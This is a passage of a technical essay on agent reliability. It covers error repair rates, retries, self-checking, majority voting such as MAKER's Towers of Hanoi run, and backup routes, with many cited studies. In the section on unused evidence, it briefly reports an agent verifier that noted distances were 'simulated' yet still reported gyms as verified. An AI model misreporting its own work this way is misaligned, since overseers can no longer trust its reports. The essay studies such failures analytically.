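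This is encouraging for current agents, but it covers only errors in the conversation. Reasoning does not remove errors already saved in a file, and those can still cause failures. In the BOBA coding chains, agents started a new conversation for every request and still failed more often on code that contained an earlier mistake.

The experiment also doesn't measure repair, because it counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous sum, even if that sum was wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested repair on an even simpler task. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records and numbered them as it went, so it only had to add one each time. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the history to a value ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and never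 corrected it.

When a reminder of the correct count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number, usually at the next step. A single reminder was less dependable in a harder version, where irrelevant text before each message disrupted the counting. Serval gave one reminder after the first error in 15 runs. Five never returned to the right count, and only 4 returned and stayed there until the end.

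In the three-state model's terms, both the error rate and the chance of repair were zero in the undisturbed task. A flawless record is therefore not evidence that a model can repair errors. However, the model was instructed to continue from its previous count, and Serval tested only one family of models without reasoning.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, in which several language models share a task. Most of the tasks were research questions. For each run, they recorded the earliest error that led to the failure. In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. Agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated"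 but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response removed the faulty state. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

The annotator was a language model, Claude, and Wang and colleagues do not report having a second, human annotator check its labels. Human labels already existed for 88 of the runs. In 59% of those runs, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the step that people had marked as decisive, although the two labels are defined slightly differently. In one of the systems, more than half of the runs also ended with a crash, after which the surrounding software issued an answer that no agent had written.

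The finding that no response worked is largely a result of sampling only failed runs, since an error that an agent had fully repaired could not be the one that led to the failure. In 11 runs, Claude placed the start of the failure later than the human label did, and in most of these the agents had repaired the earlier error before a different one made the run fail. Although a sample of failures can show what unrepaired errors look like, it can't give a recovery rate because it leaves out every run that succeeded because of a repair.

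### Recovery rates

For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the first mistake in 2,518 runs of command-line, software and bioinformatics tasks, including successful runs. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs with a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. The annotators counted a step as a mistake only if it led away from every path to a solution. This excludes harmless slips, so the recovery rate for all errors is probably higher.

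After a wrong step, the next step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Errors may cluster this way partly because a single misconception lasts for several steps, and hard tasks would also produce such clusters.

Feedback from the environment made a large difference to whether agents recovered from their mistakes. On software tasks, agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway because the environment exposed them. On command-line tasks, agents more often noticed the mistake but did not recover.

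Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found a higher recovery rate than Rahman and colleagues. In 1,259 runs, agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. The rate was 54.8% for tasks in browser and desktop applications and 32.8% for a separate set of web tasks. Two language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked all of them. Duan and colleagues counted an error as repaired once its local effect was gone, even if the agent never completed the task, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent gave no sign of having recognised the error.

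*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports that two web agents recovered from 31% and 36% of their departures from the route a person had taken. Both rates are close to the 32.8%, although a departure from one person's route is not necessarily an error.

Agents recover from errors much more often when the fault is obvious. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a coding agent recovered unaided in all 102 runs after its execution environment failed twice and then worked again. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), which deliberately makes tools fail, one automatic retry per run raised success from 31% to 50% for one model, but only from 45% to 51% and from 44% to 48% for two others. Errors of judgement are harder to see. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues annotated 1,794 coding-agent runs and found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often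 stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

If agents repaired 30.5% of their errors at every skill level, the composite curve would hardly change. For the 20-subskill task, the curve would have a width of 0.15 in p and 3.19 in log-odds. If each subskill takes two years to go from 10% to 90%, the task would reach 50% success about two months earlier than under the product model.

Some evidence suggests, however, that models that make fewer errors also repair a larger share of them. Duan and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 on largely the same browser and desktop tasks. The model with the most errors made 1.93 per run and left 1.05 unrepaired. The other two made 1.01 and 0.79, and left 0.35 and 0.31 unrepaired. The first model therefore made 1.9 and 2.4 times as many errors as the other two, but left 3.1 and 3.4 times as many unrepaired.

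If all models repaired the same share of their errors, errors made and errors left unrepaired would fall by the same factor. If each step had a second attempt and a perfect check, unrepaired errors would fall by the square of that factor. The measurements lie between these two cases, with unrepaired errors falling by roughly that factor raised to the power of 1.4 to 1.7. Dividing the product model's limiting width of 3.08 by this power gives a log-odds width of about 1.8 to 2.3, noticeably narrower than without repair. Three models are too few for a firm estimate, and some unrepaired errors do not make the task fail.

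### Checking one's own work

Without a test result or an error message, an agent has to judge its own work. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) cites a well-known finding by Huang and colleagues, first released in 2023, that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) still summarises the research in much the same way.

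*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* divides self-correction into detecting, locating and correcting an error. It found that weaker models corrected a share of their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as large as a stronger model did, and suggests that the stronger model's errors are "deeper". In simpler terms, the stronger model has already answered the easy questions correctly, so its remaining errors are on hard ones. The opposite trend in Duan and colleagues' data may be due to feedback, since their agents could see the results of their actions on the screen or in messages.

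*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that even models without special training in reasoning could recover. But an inserted error may be easier for a model to catch than one of its own, because the misunderstanding that caused its own error can also affect how it checks its work.

Telling a model to check its own work does not reliably fix its errors. When Sinha and colleagues instructed models to verify a running sum at every turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first, then declined sharply as the extra text filled their context. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

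Agents also accept much of their own faulty work. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,350 runs in which an agent had to find values and enter them in a grid. Agents declared 1,074 of the runs finished, but 393 of those contained a wrong value that the agent had entered. Even if the other 276 runs were all wrong, the agents accepted 59% of wrong results. A check with that false acceptance rate or higher multiplies the odds of success by at most 1.7, even if it never rejects a right result. A factor of 1.7 would shift the composite curve by 0.53 in log-odds, or about three months.

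A second model may also be a poor judge. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best results were 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on command-line tasks. Scout, a small model they trained for this, did better. When Scout chose among several runs by the same agent, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on command-line tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks and from 50.1% to 53.2% on bioinformatics tasks. The odds of success doubled on command-line tasks but rose by only 13% to 14% on the other two.

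### What repeated attempts buy

If a problem has success rate p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1−p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But across a set of problems, the unsolved share often shrinks only as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that average success follows such a power law if and only if the distribution of the problems' success rates also follows a power law near zero.

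*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. Suppose the density of problems with success rate p is about c·p^(α−1) when p is small. Then

unsolved share = average of (1−p)^k ≈ c·Γ(α)·k^(−α).

Γ(α) is the gamma function, which is constant for a given α. The formula works because the problems still unsolved after k attempts are mainly those with success rates below about 1/k, and their share shrinks as a power of k.

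For example, if problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k+1), or 10% after nine attempts. If every problem had the average success rate of 50%, 0.2% would remain unsolved after nine attempts. The difference is larger when a task has many steps. In a 20-step task with a perfect check at each step, an even chance of completing the task takes five attempts per step if every step has a 50% success rate, but 29 if the steps' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

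First-attempt accuracy is a poor guide to how much retries will help. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, a small DeepSeek model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. A larger one solved 14% of six-digit multiplications in base 7 on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. If the problems in each set had been equally hard, the expected success rates within 32 attempts would have been 93% and 99%.

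Retries can even change which model looks better. On pairs of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-8B solved 13.2% of pairs in one attempt and Qwen3-4B only 4.8%, but with 128 attempts they solved 37.2% and 38.0%. (The sampling settings also differed between the single and repeated attempts.)

Task difficulty also varies for agents, so retries help less than the average success rate would suggest. OpenHands, a coding agent whose results Yang cites, solved 26.8% of tasks in one attempt and 44.1% in five fresh attempts. If all tasks had been equally hard, five attempts would have solved 79.0%. In *Bank-World* (2026), four frontier models attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. In one of the benchmark's settings, each model failed all eight attempts on 5 to 8 of the tasks. Even with a perfect check for identifying successful attempts, eight attempts would therefore have completed only 68%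 to 80% of tasks, depending on the model.

These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but an agent still has to recognise the right one. Brown and colleagues (2024), whose work Iyengar cites, found that when a reward model (a model trained to score answers) makes the choice, accuracy levels off well below the share of problems solved at least once. An accepted answer is also most likely to be wrong on the problems that need the most retries. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this for a check that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts 5% of the wrong ones, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong when p is 50%, but 49% are wrong when p is 5%. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with manual checks and also found that wrongly accepted solutions were more common on harder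 benchmarks, and that taking more samples did not get rid of them.

### What a failed attempt leaves behind

A failed attempt can help a model correct its error or give it a bad example to follow. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that some developers keep failed actions in the context so that the model can see what went wrong, while others clear old tool results to save space.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that six small language models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, were more likely to repeat an action after its failure was recorded in their context. When the models had four possible actions, their average probability of choosing the one that had just failed rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. Most of the increase came from having the exact text of the action in the context, and the probability rose even when a neutral message replaced the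 error message.

Deleting the failed attempt from the context did not help. These models always chose the most likely next action, so when given the original context again, they usually made the same mistake. Exact repeats became 2.6 times as common. Replacing the failed action with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

Larger models seem less prone to such loops. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), agents repeated the same call in 12.1% of the runs in which they tried to recover from an obstacle, and divided the work into smaller steps in 86.8%. Models can still get stuck when they make small edits. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) had models with 24 to 32 billion parameters rewrite only the lines of a program that a failing test pointed to. Sixteen such attempts per program fixed 6.8% of the programs, while a single fresh attempt fixed 10.1%. In almost half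 of the repairs, the model reproduced the removed code exactly. Targeted repair was also rarely possible, because the largest group of faulty programs passed every test that the model could see.

In Yang's model, a failed attempt can only do harm, so clearing the context before a retry always helps. Experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues suggest an exception. The researchers stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a grid and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The new model got 66% of the remaining entries right when given a truthful note about the error, compared with 51% when given an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the grid still held the wrong one.

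They found a similar pattern with changes to a database. When a change had not taken effect, a message reporting success rather than failure lowered task completion from 45% to 28%. When it had taken effect, the same message raised completion from 38% to 49%. These edits falsified the history, which is worse than just deleting it. Still, an agent that starts afresh in an environment it has already changed may need to know about the change.

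### What remains unmeasured

The retry formulas need success rates over repeated attempts at individual steps of a longer task. Such data are scarce, and the best measurements are for whole problems. Data on false acceptance rates for individual steps are also scarce, and researchers have measured these rates mainly on short programming and mathematics problems.

One input to the three-state model is the share of errors that escape. Rahman and colleagues' runs suggest about 70%, but they leave out harmless slips. Duan and colleagues' runs suggest about 48%, but they include errors that may not spoil the task. Neither set of runs gives the chance per step that the damage becomes permanent. Researchers could estimate that chance by saving a run at successive steps after an error and testing whether an agent can still succeed from each one.

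How a failed attempt affects the next one is also uncertain for current agents. A test could retry failed tasks with and without the earlier attempt in context, but it would have to reset the environment in both cases.

The most important unknown for the sharpness of the composite curve is how repair changes as agents improve. Measuring error and repair rates for many successive models on the same tasks would settle whether repair mainly makes success rise earlier or also makes it rise more steeply.

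## Voting and the thresholds that error correction creates

The corrections described so far need a verifier or feedback from the environment. An agent with neither can still attempt a step several times and keep the most common answer. Voting only requires comparing answers with each other, and it can make the composite curve much steeper than multiplying subskill success rates does.

### Two out of three

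Suppose a step has one right answer and one wrong one, and three copies of an agent answer independently, each right with probability p. The majority is right if all three copies are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1−p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Taking the majority answer from three independent attempts raises a success rate of 90% to 97.2% and one of 60% to 64.8%. It leaves 50% unchanged and lowers 40% to 35.2%. Voting favours the more likely answer, so it helps when the single-attempt success rate p is above 1/2 and harms when p is below 1/2. For a single skill, the 10–90 width, which is the range over which success rises from 10% to 90%, shrinks from 0.80 to 0.61 in p and from 4.39 to 2.83 in log-odds.

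If the agent takes a majority of three votes on every step of the 20-subskill task, composite success reaches 50% at p = 0.889 instead of 0.966. Voting widens the range over which composite success rises from 10% to 90% from 0.10 to 0.16 in p, but narrows it from 3.14 to 1.76 in log-odds.

The effect of voting depends greatly on what the copies vote on. At p = 0.9, a single run of the 20-subskill task succeeds 12% of the time. Having three copies vote on each step raises this to 57%. But if the three copies each complete the whole task and vote only at the end, at least two of them are right 4% of the time.

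Computer engineers met the same problem in the 1960s. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, consider a machine with a 37% chance of completing its mission without a fault. Their formula gives a 31% chance if the whole machine is triplicated, and a 95% chance if it is divided into 60 modules, each triplicated and followed by a vote.

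### Why redundancy steepens the curve

Birnbaum, Esary and Saunders (1961) proved that such thresholds are common. Their theorem covers systems in which a working component never causes the system to fail, and in which components fail independently and all have reliability p. Under mild conditions, the system's reliability h(p) is S-shaped and equals p at one critical value between 0 and 1. The system is less reliable than a single component below that value and more reliable above it.

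The critical value is 1/2 for a majority vote of three and about 0.983 for the 20-subskill task with a three-way vote on every step. Above 0.983, the agent completes all 20 steps more often than it would complete one step without voting.

The theorem builds on work by Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*. One of their results, which Esary and Marshall (1971), in *Some classes of distributions closed under the formation of coherent systems*, cite as a special case of a broader inequality, is

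p(1−p)·h′(p) ≥ h(p)·(1−h(p)).

Here h′ is the slope of the system's curve. Dividing both sides by h(1−h) turns the left side into the slope of the system's log-odds against the component's log-odds, so that slope is always at least 1. The S-shape follows because once the system's log-odds exceed the component's, they remain higher as the component improves.

The inequality also limits how gradual a composite curve can be. If the components are independent and improve together, a chain, a set of backups, a vote or any mixture of them has a 10–90 width no greater than that of a single skill, which is 4.39 in log-odds and 0.80 in p.

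Repeating the arrangement sharpens the threshold. Birnbaum and colleagues' theorem implies that repeatedly replacing each component with a copy of the whole system drives reliability toward 1 if it starts above the critical value and toward 0 if it starts below. With majorities of three, a success rate of 60% rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and then 97% after five rounds, which take 243 copies. A success rate of 40% falls to 3% over the same five rounds.

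### When the voters also fail

In a physical machine, the part that counts the votes can break too. von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked whether a machine could work reliably even so. Suppose each input to a three-way vote is wrong with probability η, and the voting part gives the opposite of the correct output with probability ε. The output is then wrong with probability

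η′ = ε + (1−2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

There is a second threshold, in the quality of the voters, at ε = 1/6. Below it, repeated voting holds the error rate at a stable level slightly above ε. With ε at 8%, for example, the error rate settles at about 10%. If ε is 1/6 or more, every further vote brings the output closer to a coin toss.

The formula requires independent inputs that should all agree, which a real network does not always provide. Von Neumann's full construction works only for ε below 0.73% and roughly triples the number of parts with each additional layer. He therefore proposed a second design, in which a bundle of wires carries each signal and special parts repeatedly bring the wires back towards agreement. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, reports that 60,000-fold redundancy in this design would reduce an error rate of 1 in 200 to 1 in 10^20.

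Imperfect voting circuits also limit how finely a machine should be divided. In Lyons and Vanderkulk's example, with voting circuits that are 99.9% reliable, the machine reaches its highest reliability, 98.8%, at about 1,000 modules. With more modules, the extra voting circuits cause more failures than they prevent.

A system of language models largely avoids this problem because ordinary software can count the votes. In practice, only the models' own errors remain.

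### How MAKER works

MAKER, a system that Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin presented in November 2025, applies voting to very long chains. Each call to a language model handles a single step and receives only the information needed for it. MAKER calls the model repeatedly on the same step until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes that answer to the next step. It discards responses that are too long or in the wrong format as suspicious, without counting them as votes.

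The chance that the right answer wins has a simple formula. Suppose again that there is one wrong answer. If the right answer wins after j votes for the wrong one, it has j + k votes, and that particular sequence of votes has probability p^(j+k)·(1−p)^j. Now swap every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins, and the probability is p^j·(1−p)^(j+k). The first probability is (p/(1−p))^k times the second, whatever j is. The same ratio therefore holds for the total chances of winning, so the right answer wins with probability

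s = p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k).

The odds of a correct step are the original odds to the power of k, which means that voting multiplies the log-odds by k. (A verifier with fixed error rates, by contrast, adds a constant to them.) The composite curve for any number of steps is therefore k times as steep in log-odds. For 20 subskills:

| Lead required (k) | p at 10% composite success | p at 50% | p at 90% | 10–90 width in p | Log-odds of p at 50% | 10–90 width in log-odds |
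|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 3.34 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 0.741 | 0.842 | 0.932 | 0.19 | 1.67 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.668 | 0.753 | 0.852 | 0.18 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.604 | 0.661 | 0.741 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.583 | 0.628 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

As with retries, a lead of 3 makes the task's rise wider in p but narrower in log-odds, here by a factor of three. If each subskill takes two years to go from 10% to 90%, the task makes the same rise in less than six months with a lead of 3 and less than two months with a lead of 10. As the lead k grows, the curve approaches a vertical step at p = 1/2.

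### A million steps

To complete a million steps with 90% probability, an agent can fail at each step only about once in 9.5 million attempts, so the log-odds of a correct step must reach 16.07. If each vote is right with probability p, this requires a lead k of at least 16.07/ln(p/(1−p)), rounded up. Each vote raises or lowers the right answer's lead by one, for an average gain of 2p − 1, so reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes.

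| Success rate of one call (p) | Lead needed | Average votes per step | Votes for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 | 4 million |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 10 million |
| 0.6 | 40 | 200 | 200 million |
| 0.51 | 402 | 20,100 | 20 billion |
| 0.5 | none suffices | – | – |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.9, a task of a billion steps needs a lead of 11 instead of 8. Under the product model, by contrast, a longer task needs a more reliable agent.

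The number of votes needed per step rises steeply as p approaches 1/2. If p exceeds 1/2 by a small amount d, that number is roughly proportional to 1/d². A developer with a fixed budget will therefore be unable to complete the task even when p is well above 1/2. The transition to success can still be abrupt. With the lead fixed at 8, the success rate on the million-step task rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from 0.835 to 0.882, which takes about two months at the assumed pace of progress.

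The formula also explains why MAKER gives each call only one step. If a call handles m steps, two responses match only if they agree on all of them. With the same required vote lead, the expected cost is about 1/p^(m−1) times as high as with one step per call. For p = 0.9 and 100 steps per call, that is a factor of about 34,000.

### The Towers of Hanoi run

The developers tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) contrasts this test with earlier ones by Apple, in which reasoning models working on their own failed completely beyond about eight disks.

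In MAKER, each call received the previous move, the current position of the disks and a rule for choosing the next move. It had to return the next move and the resulting position, and the winning response supplied the position for the next call.

The developers measured error rates on a sample of steps with known answers, then used the formula to estimate each model's cost for the full run. Among the commercial models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but GPT-4.1-mini would cost least overall. Choosing it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less reliable. The run needed a lead of 3 votes, and so at least three million calls.

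MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. By the formula, the chance of this with a lead of 3 votes is at least 95% if single calls are wrong less than about 0.36% of the time. One successful run cannot confirm that probability, but the number of undecided steps also fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, which matches the theory.

Discarding suspicious responses mattered mainly because errors clustered on certain steps. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, but they were too rare to affect the average much. The developers counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors at a uniform rate would have produced one or two such steps at most. When the developers allowed long responses and used a program to repair faulty formatting, they found many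 more. Discarding long and badly formatted responses removed some of these clusters, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason.

But long responses can still be right, so *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) keeps them and weights each vote based on how often responses of that length are correct.

### The likeliest answer has to be right

Voting requires the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong one. This means a success rate above 1/2 only if all errors agree on the same wrong answer. If errors are spread over several answers, voting can work even when most responses are wrong. Suppose the right answer gets 40% of votes and three wrong answers get 20% each. If voting continues until one answer leads every other by 10 votes, the right answer wins at least 99.7% of the time.

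For voting to make a long task reliable, the right answer has to be the model's most likely answer at every step. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong one 70% of the time, voting until one answer is 3 votes ahead cuts its success rate at that step to 7%. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of being like this, a million-step task cannot succeed more than about 37% of the time, however many votes it uses.

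*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measured how common such cases are in a less regular task. GPT-OSS-120B judged whether coding agents' work met particular criteria, giving nine verdicts on each. For 80.2% of the criteria, most verdicts were right, and a vote of seven was right 99.6% of the time. For the other 19.8%, single verdicts were right 10.5% of the time and a vote of nine was never right. The zero follows from the sorting, because the researchers put a criterion in this group if most of its nine verdicts were wrong. The 10.5% is more informative, because it means the model gave the same wrong verdict nearly every time. A chain of 20 steps with this mix would succeed about 1% of the time, even with unlimited votes.

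When accuracy varies across steps, adding votes can also help at first and then harm. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of all questions and 45% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 67.5% with one vote, 69.9% with three and 68.9% with nine, and it then falls towards 50% as more votes are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) gives five mixtures that all have 75% accuracy with a single vote, but whose accuracy rises, falls, stays constant or reverses direction with more votes.

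Even if every step is above the threshold, the average success rate overstates what voting can do. If every call succeeds 75% of the time, the agent completes the 20-subskill task 48% of the time with a lead of 3 votes. If half the steps succeed 95% of the time and the other half 55%, the average is still 75%, but the agent completes the task only 1% of the time with the same lead. A lead of 20 raises this to 84%. With enough votes, the hardest step determines when a task becomes feasible, and different tasks cross their thresholds at different times.

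### What independent samples can and cannot do

*The Six Sigma Agent*, which uses voting in business workflows, assumes that errors are independent because each call uses a different random seed. This is reasonable for repeated calls with the same prompt, but a new seed does not help if the prompt misleads the model most of the time, and errors then become correlated across a set of steps. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that if each vote is correct with probability p and votes have a positive correlation ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes never falls below p(1−p)ρ, however many voters there are. Using different models helps only if they do not share blind spots.

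Developers can check for this problem before running many votes. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) proposes making two calls per question on a set with known answers and counting how often both are right or both wrong. These counts do not determine the whole curve, but they put bounds on how much voting can help. In the paper's experiments, one model was less accurate than another on single calls but more accurate after voting. MAKER's developers made a similar check before their main run by running GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 steps, and found no step that it got wrong both times.

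At an error rate of 0.1%, however, independent errors would coincide on only 0.01 of those 10,000 steps on average. The check could therefore rule out a large group of misleading steps, but it could not rule out a rate of one misleading step in a hundred thousand, which would mean about ten in the full puzzle.

### Tasks without a given list of steps

The Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well because its steps are nearly uniform, each has exactly one correct answer, and the prompt contains the rule for finding it. A few lines of ordinary code could apply that rule. Cognizant acknowledges that MAKER carries out a known plan and names planning and idea generation as the next step.

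MAKER's developers first tried a more general version of the system on multiplication. Some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the system repeats this until the parts are small enough to solve. With enough votes, GPT-4.1-mini solved every product of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of products of six-digit numbers. But multiplication has a single right answer and well-known ways to divide the work. For a research question or a large software design, the plan a model is most likely to produce may not be a good one, and two good plans may not match closely enough to count as votes for the same answer.

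*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tested voting in a chain where one model keeps control throughout. GPT-OSS-120B had to compute an MD5 hash, a digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent calls. At each call, it passed an arithmetic operation to separate copies of the model, and three of them voted on the result. The copies sometimes made mistakes with large numbers, but voting corrected most of these. Runs nearly always failed because the controlling model had carried an intermediate value forward incorrectly. Those runs still failed when all the arithmetic was corrected.

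MAKER avoids this failure by making the current position part of every answer, so that the votes cover it too. This is easy when the position is just 20 disks on three pegs. A coding agent would have to include everything it has learned about a program in every answer, and anything it leaves out of the vote still gets only one attempt.

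## Several routes to success, and backups that fail together

Retrying, repairing and voting all use one way of doing the task, but many tasks can be done in several ways. An agent that cannot find the cause of a bug might restore the last version of the program that worked, or replace the faulty library with another. Each of these is a route, a set of subskills that completes the task if they all succeed.

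A retry repeats the same method, and a vote compares several answers to the same step. A different route uses at least some different subskills, so it can succeed where no number of retries would. In the earlier example, each of 20 steps had a 2% chance of being impossible to fix by retrying, which limited success to 67%. If the agent also has a second method for every step, with an independent 2% chance of being useless there, the limit rises to 99%.

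A retry with a slightly changed input can act as a new route, depending on what caused the failure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe an experiment by Ammann and Knight on programs with known faults. When the researchers slightly altered an input that had made a program fail, the program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault.

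### Combining routes

Let Rj be the success rate of route j, which under the product model is the product of its own subskills' success rates. If m routes fail independently, and the agent can tell when one has failed and try another, the task fails only when every route fails:

P = 1 − (1−R1)(1−R2)…(1−Rm).

As long as all the routes are unreliable, P is close to the sum of their success rates, and the best route usually accounts for nearly all of that sum. For example, when every subskill works half the time, a route with 5 subskills succeeds 3% of the time and a route with 20 succeeds about once in a million attempts. The early part of the composite curve therefore follows the curve of the shorter route.

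A shortcut may need harder subskills, however. Suppose that the log-odds of each subskill on a route are x − d, where x is the agent's general level and d is the extra difficulty of that route. The earlier approximation for long chains then gives

R ≈ exp(−e^(−(x − d − ln n))).

The route with the smallest value of d + ln n becomes reliable first, where n is the number of subskills and d is their difficulty in log-odds. A shortcut with 5 subskills therefore becomes reliable before a route with 20 if its subskills are harder by less than ln 4, or 1.39 in log-odds. That is roughly the difference between 96% and 99% success on each subskill, and at those rates both routes succeed about 82% of the time (0.96^5 ≈ 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82).

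The next table shows what extra routes do to the curve if all subskills are equally reliable and fail independently.

| Arrangement | p at 10% composite success | p at 50% | p at 90% | 10–90 width in p | Log-odds of p at 50% | 10–90 width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route of 20 subskills | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 3.34 | 3.14 |
| One route of 20 and one of 5 | 0.631 | 0.861 | 0.961 | 0.33 | 1.82 | 2.66 |
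| Two separate routes of 20 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.981 | 0.12 | 2.76 | 2.12 |
| Five separate routes of 20 | 0.824 | 0.903 | 0.951 | 0.13 | 2.23 | 1.43 |
| Two routes of 20 that share 5 subskills | 0.863 | 0.944 | 0.986 | 0.12 | 2.83 | 2.43 |
| One route of 20 with a backup for each subskill | 0.670 | 0.815 | 0.928 | 0.26 | 1.49 | 1.84 |

Like retries with a perfect check, independent routes make the success rate rise earlier and, in log-odds, more steeply, because their chances of failure multiply together. If each subskill takes two years to go from 10% to 90%, a task makes the same rise in about 17 months with one route and 12 months with two separate routes.

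Shared subskills weaken this effect at the top of the curve. If two routes share 5 of their 20 subskills, the task reaches 10% success at almost the same time as with separate routes but reaches 90% nearly two months later. By then, most of the remaining failures come from the shared subskills. For instance, every way of fixing a bug requires the agent to understand the report and save its changes to the right place. If a step common to all routes works 90% of the time, adding routes cannot raise the task's success rate above 90%.

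### Where to put the backup

If a task takes ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, an agent with one route succeeds 0.9^10 = 35% of the time. With a second route of ten separate steps, it succeeds 1 − (1 − 0.35)² = 58% of the time. If it has a backup for each step instead, each step fails 1% of the time, and the agent succeeds 0.99^10 = 90% of the time.

Both arrangements contain 20 methods. An agent with two complete routes has to finish one of them. If it instead has a backup at every step, it can use either method at each of the ten steps, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible routes, including the original two. Backups at each step therefore never do worse than complete routes made of the same methods, as long as switching carries no penalty.

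That condition is hard to meet, because a backup for step four must produce something that step five can use, and the agent must notice a failure as soon as it happens. For example, restoring an old version of a program and patching the new one share hardly any intermediate results, so an agent cannot combine half of one with half of the other. With two complete routes, the agent only has to check the result at the end. Backups for single steps are more realistic when the steps have standard results, as in retrieving a file or converting it to another format.

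### Students with two methods

Educational researchers have a well-developed version of the route model. In *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis*, de la Torre and Douglas (2008) fitted such a model to students' answers to fraction-subtraction problems. To solve 4⅓ − 1⅔, a student can borrow from the whole number to get 3 4/3 − 1⅔, or convert both numbers to improper fractions to get 13/3 − 5/3. Both methods give 2⅔, but they need partly different skills.

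In their model, a student who has mastered all the skills for at least one method answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Any other student answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. Apart from slips and guesses, this is the route formula applied to a single person, who needs every skill within a method but only one of the two methods.

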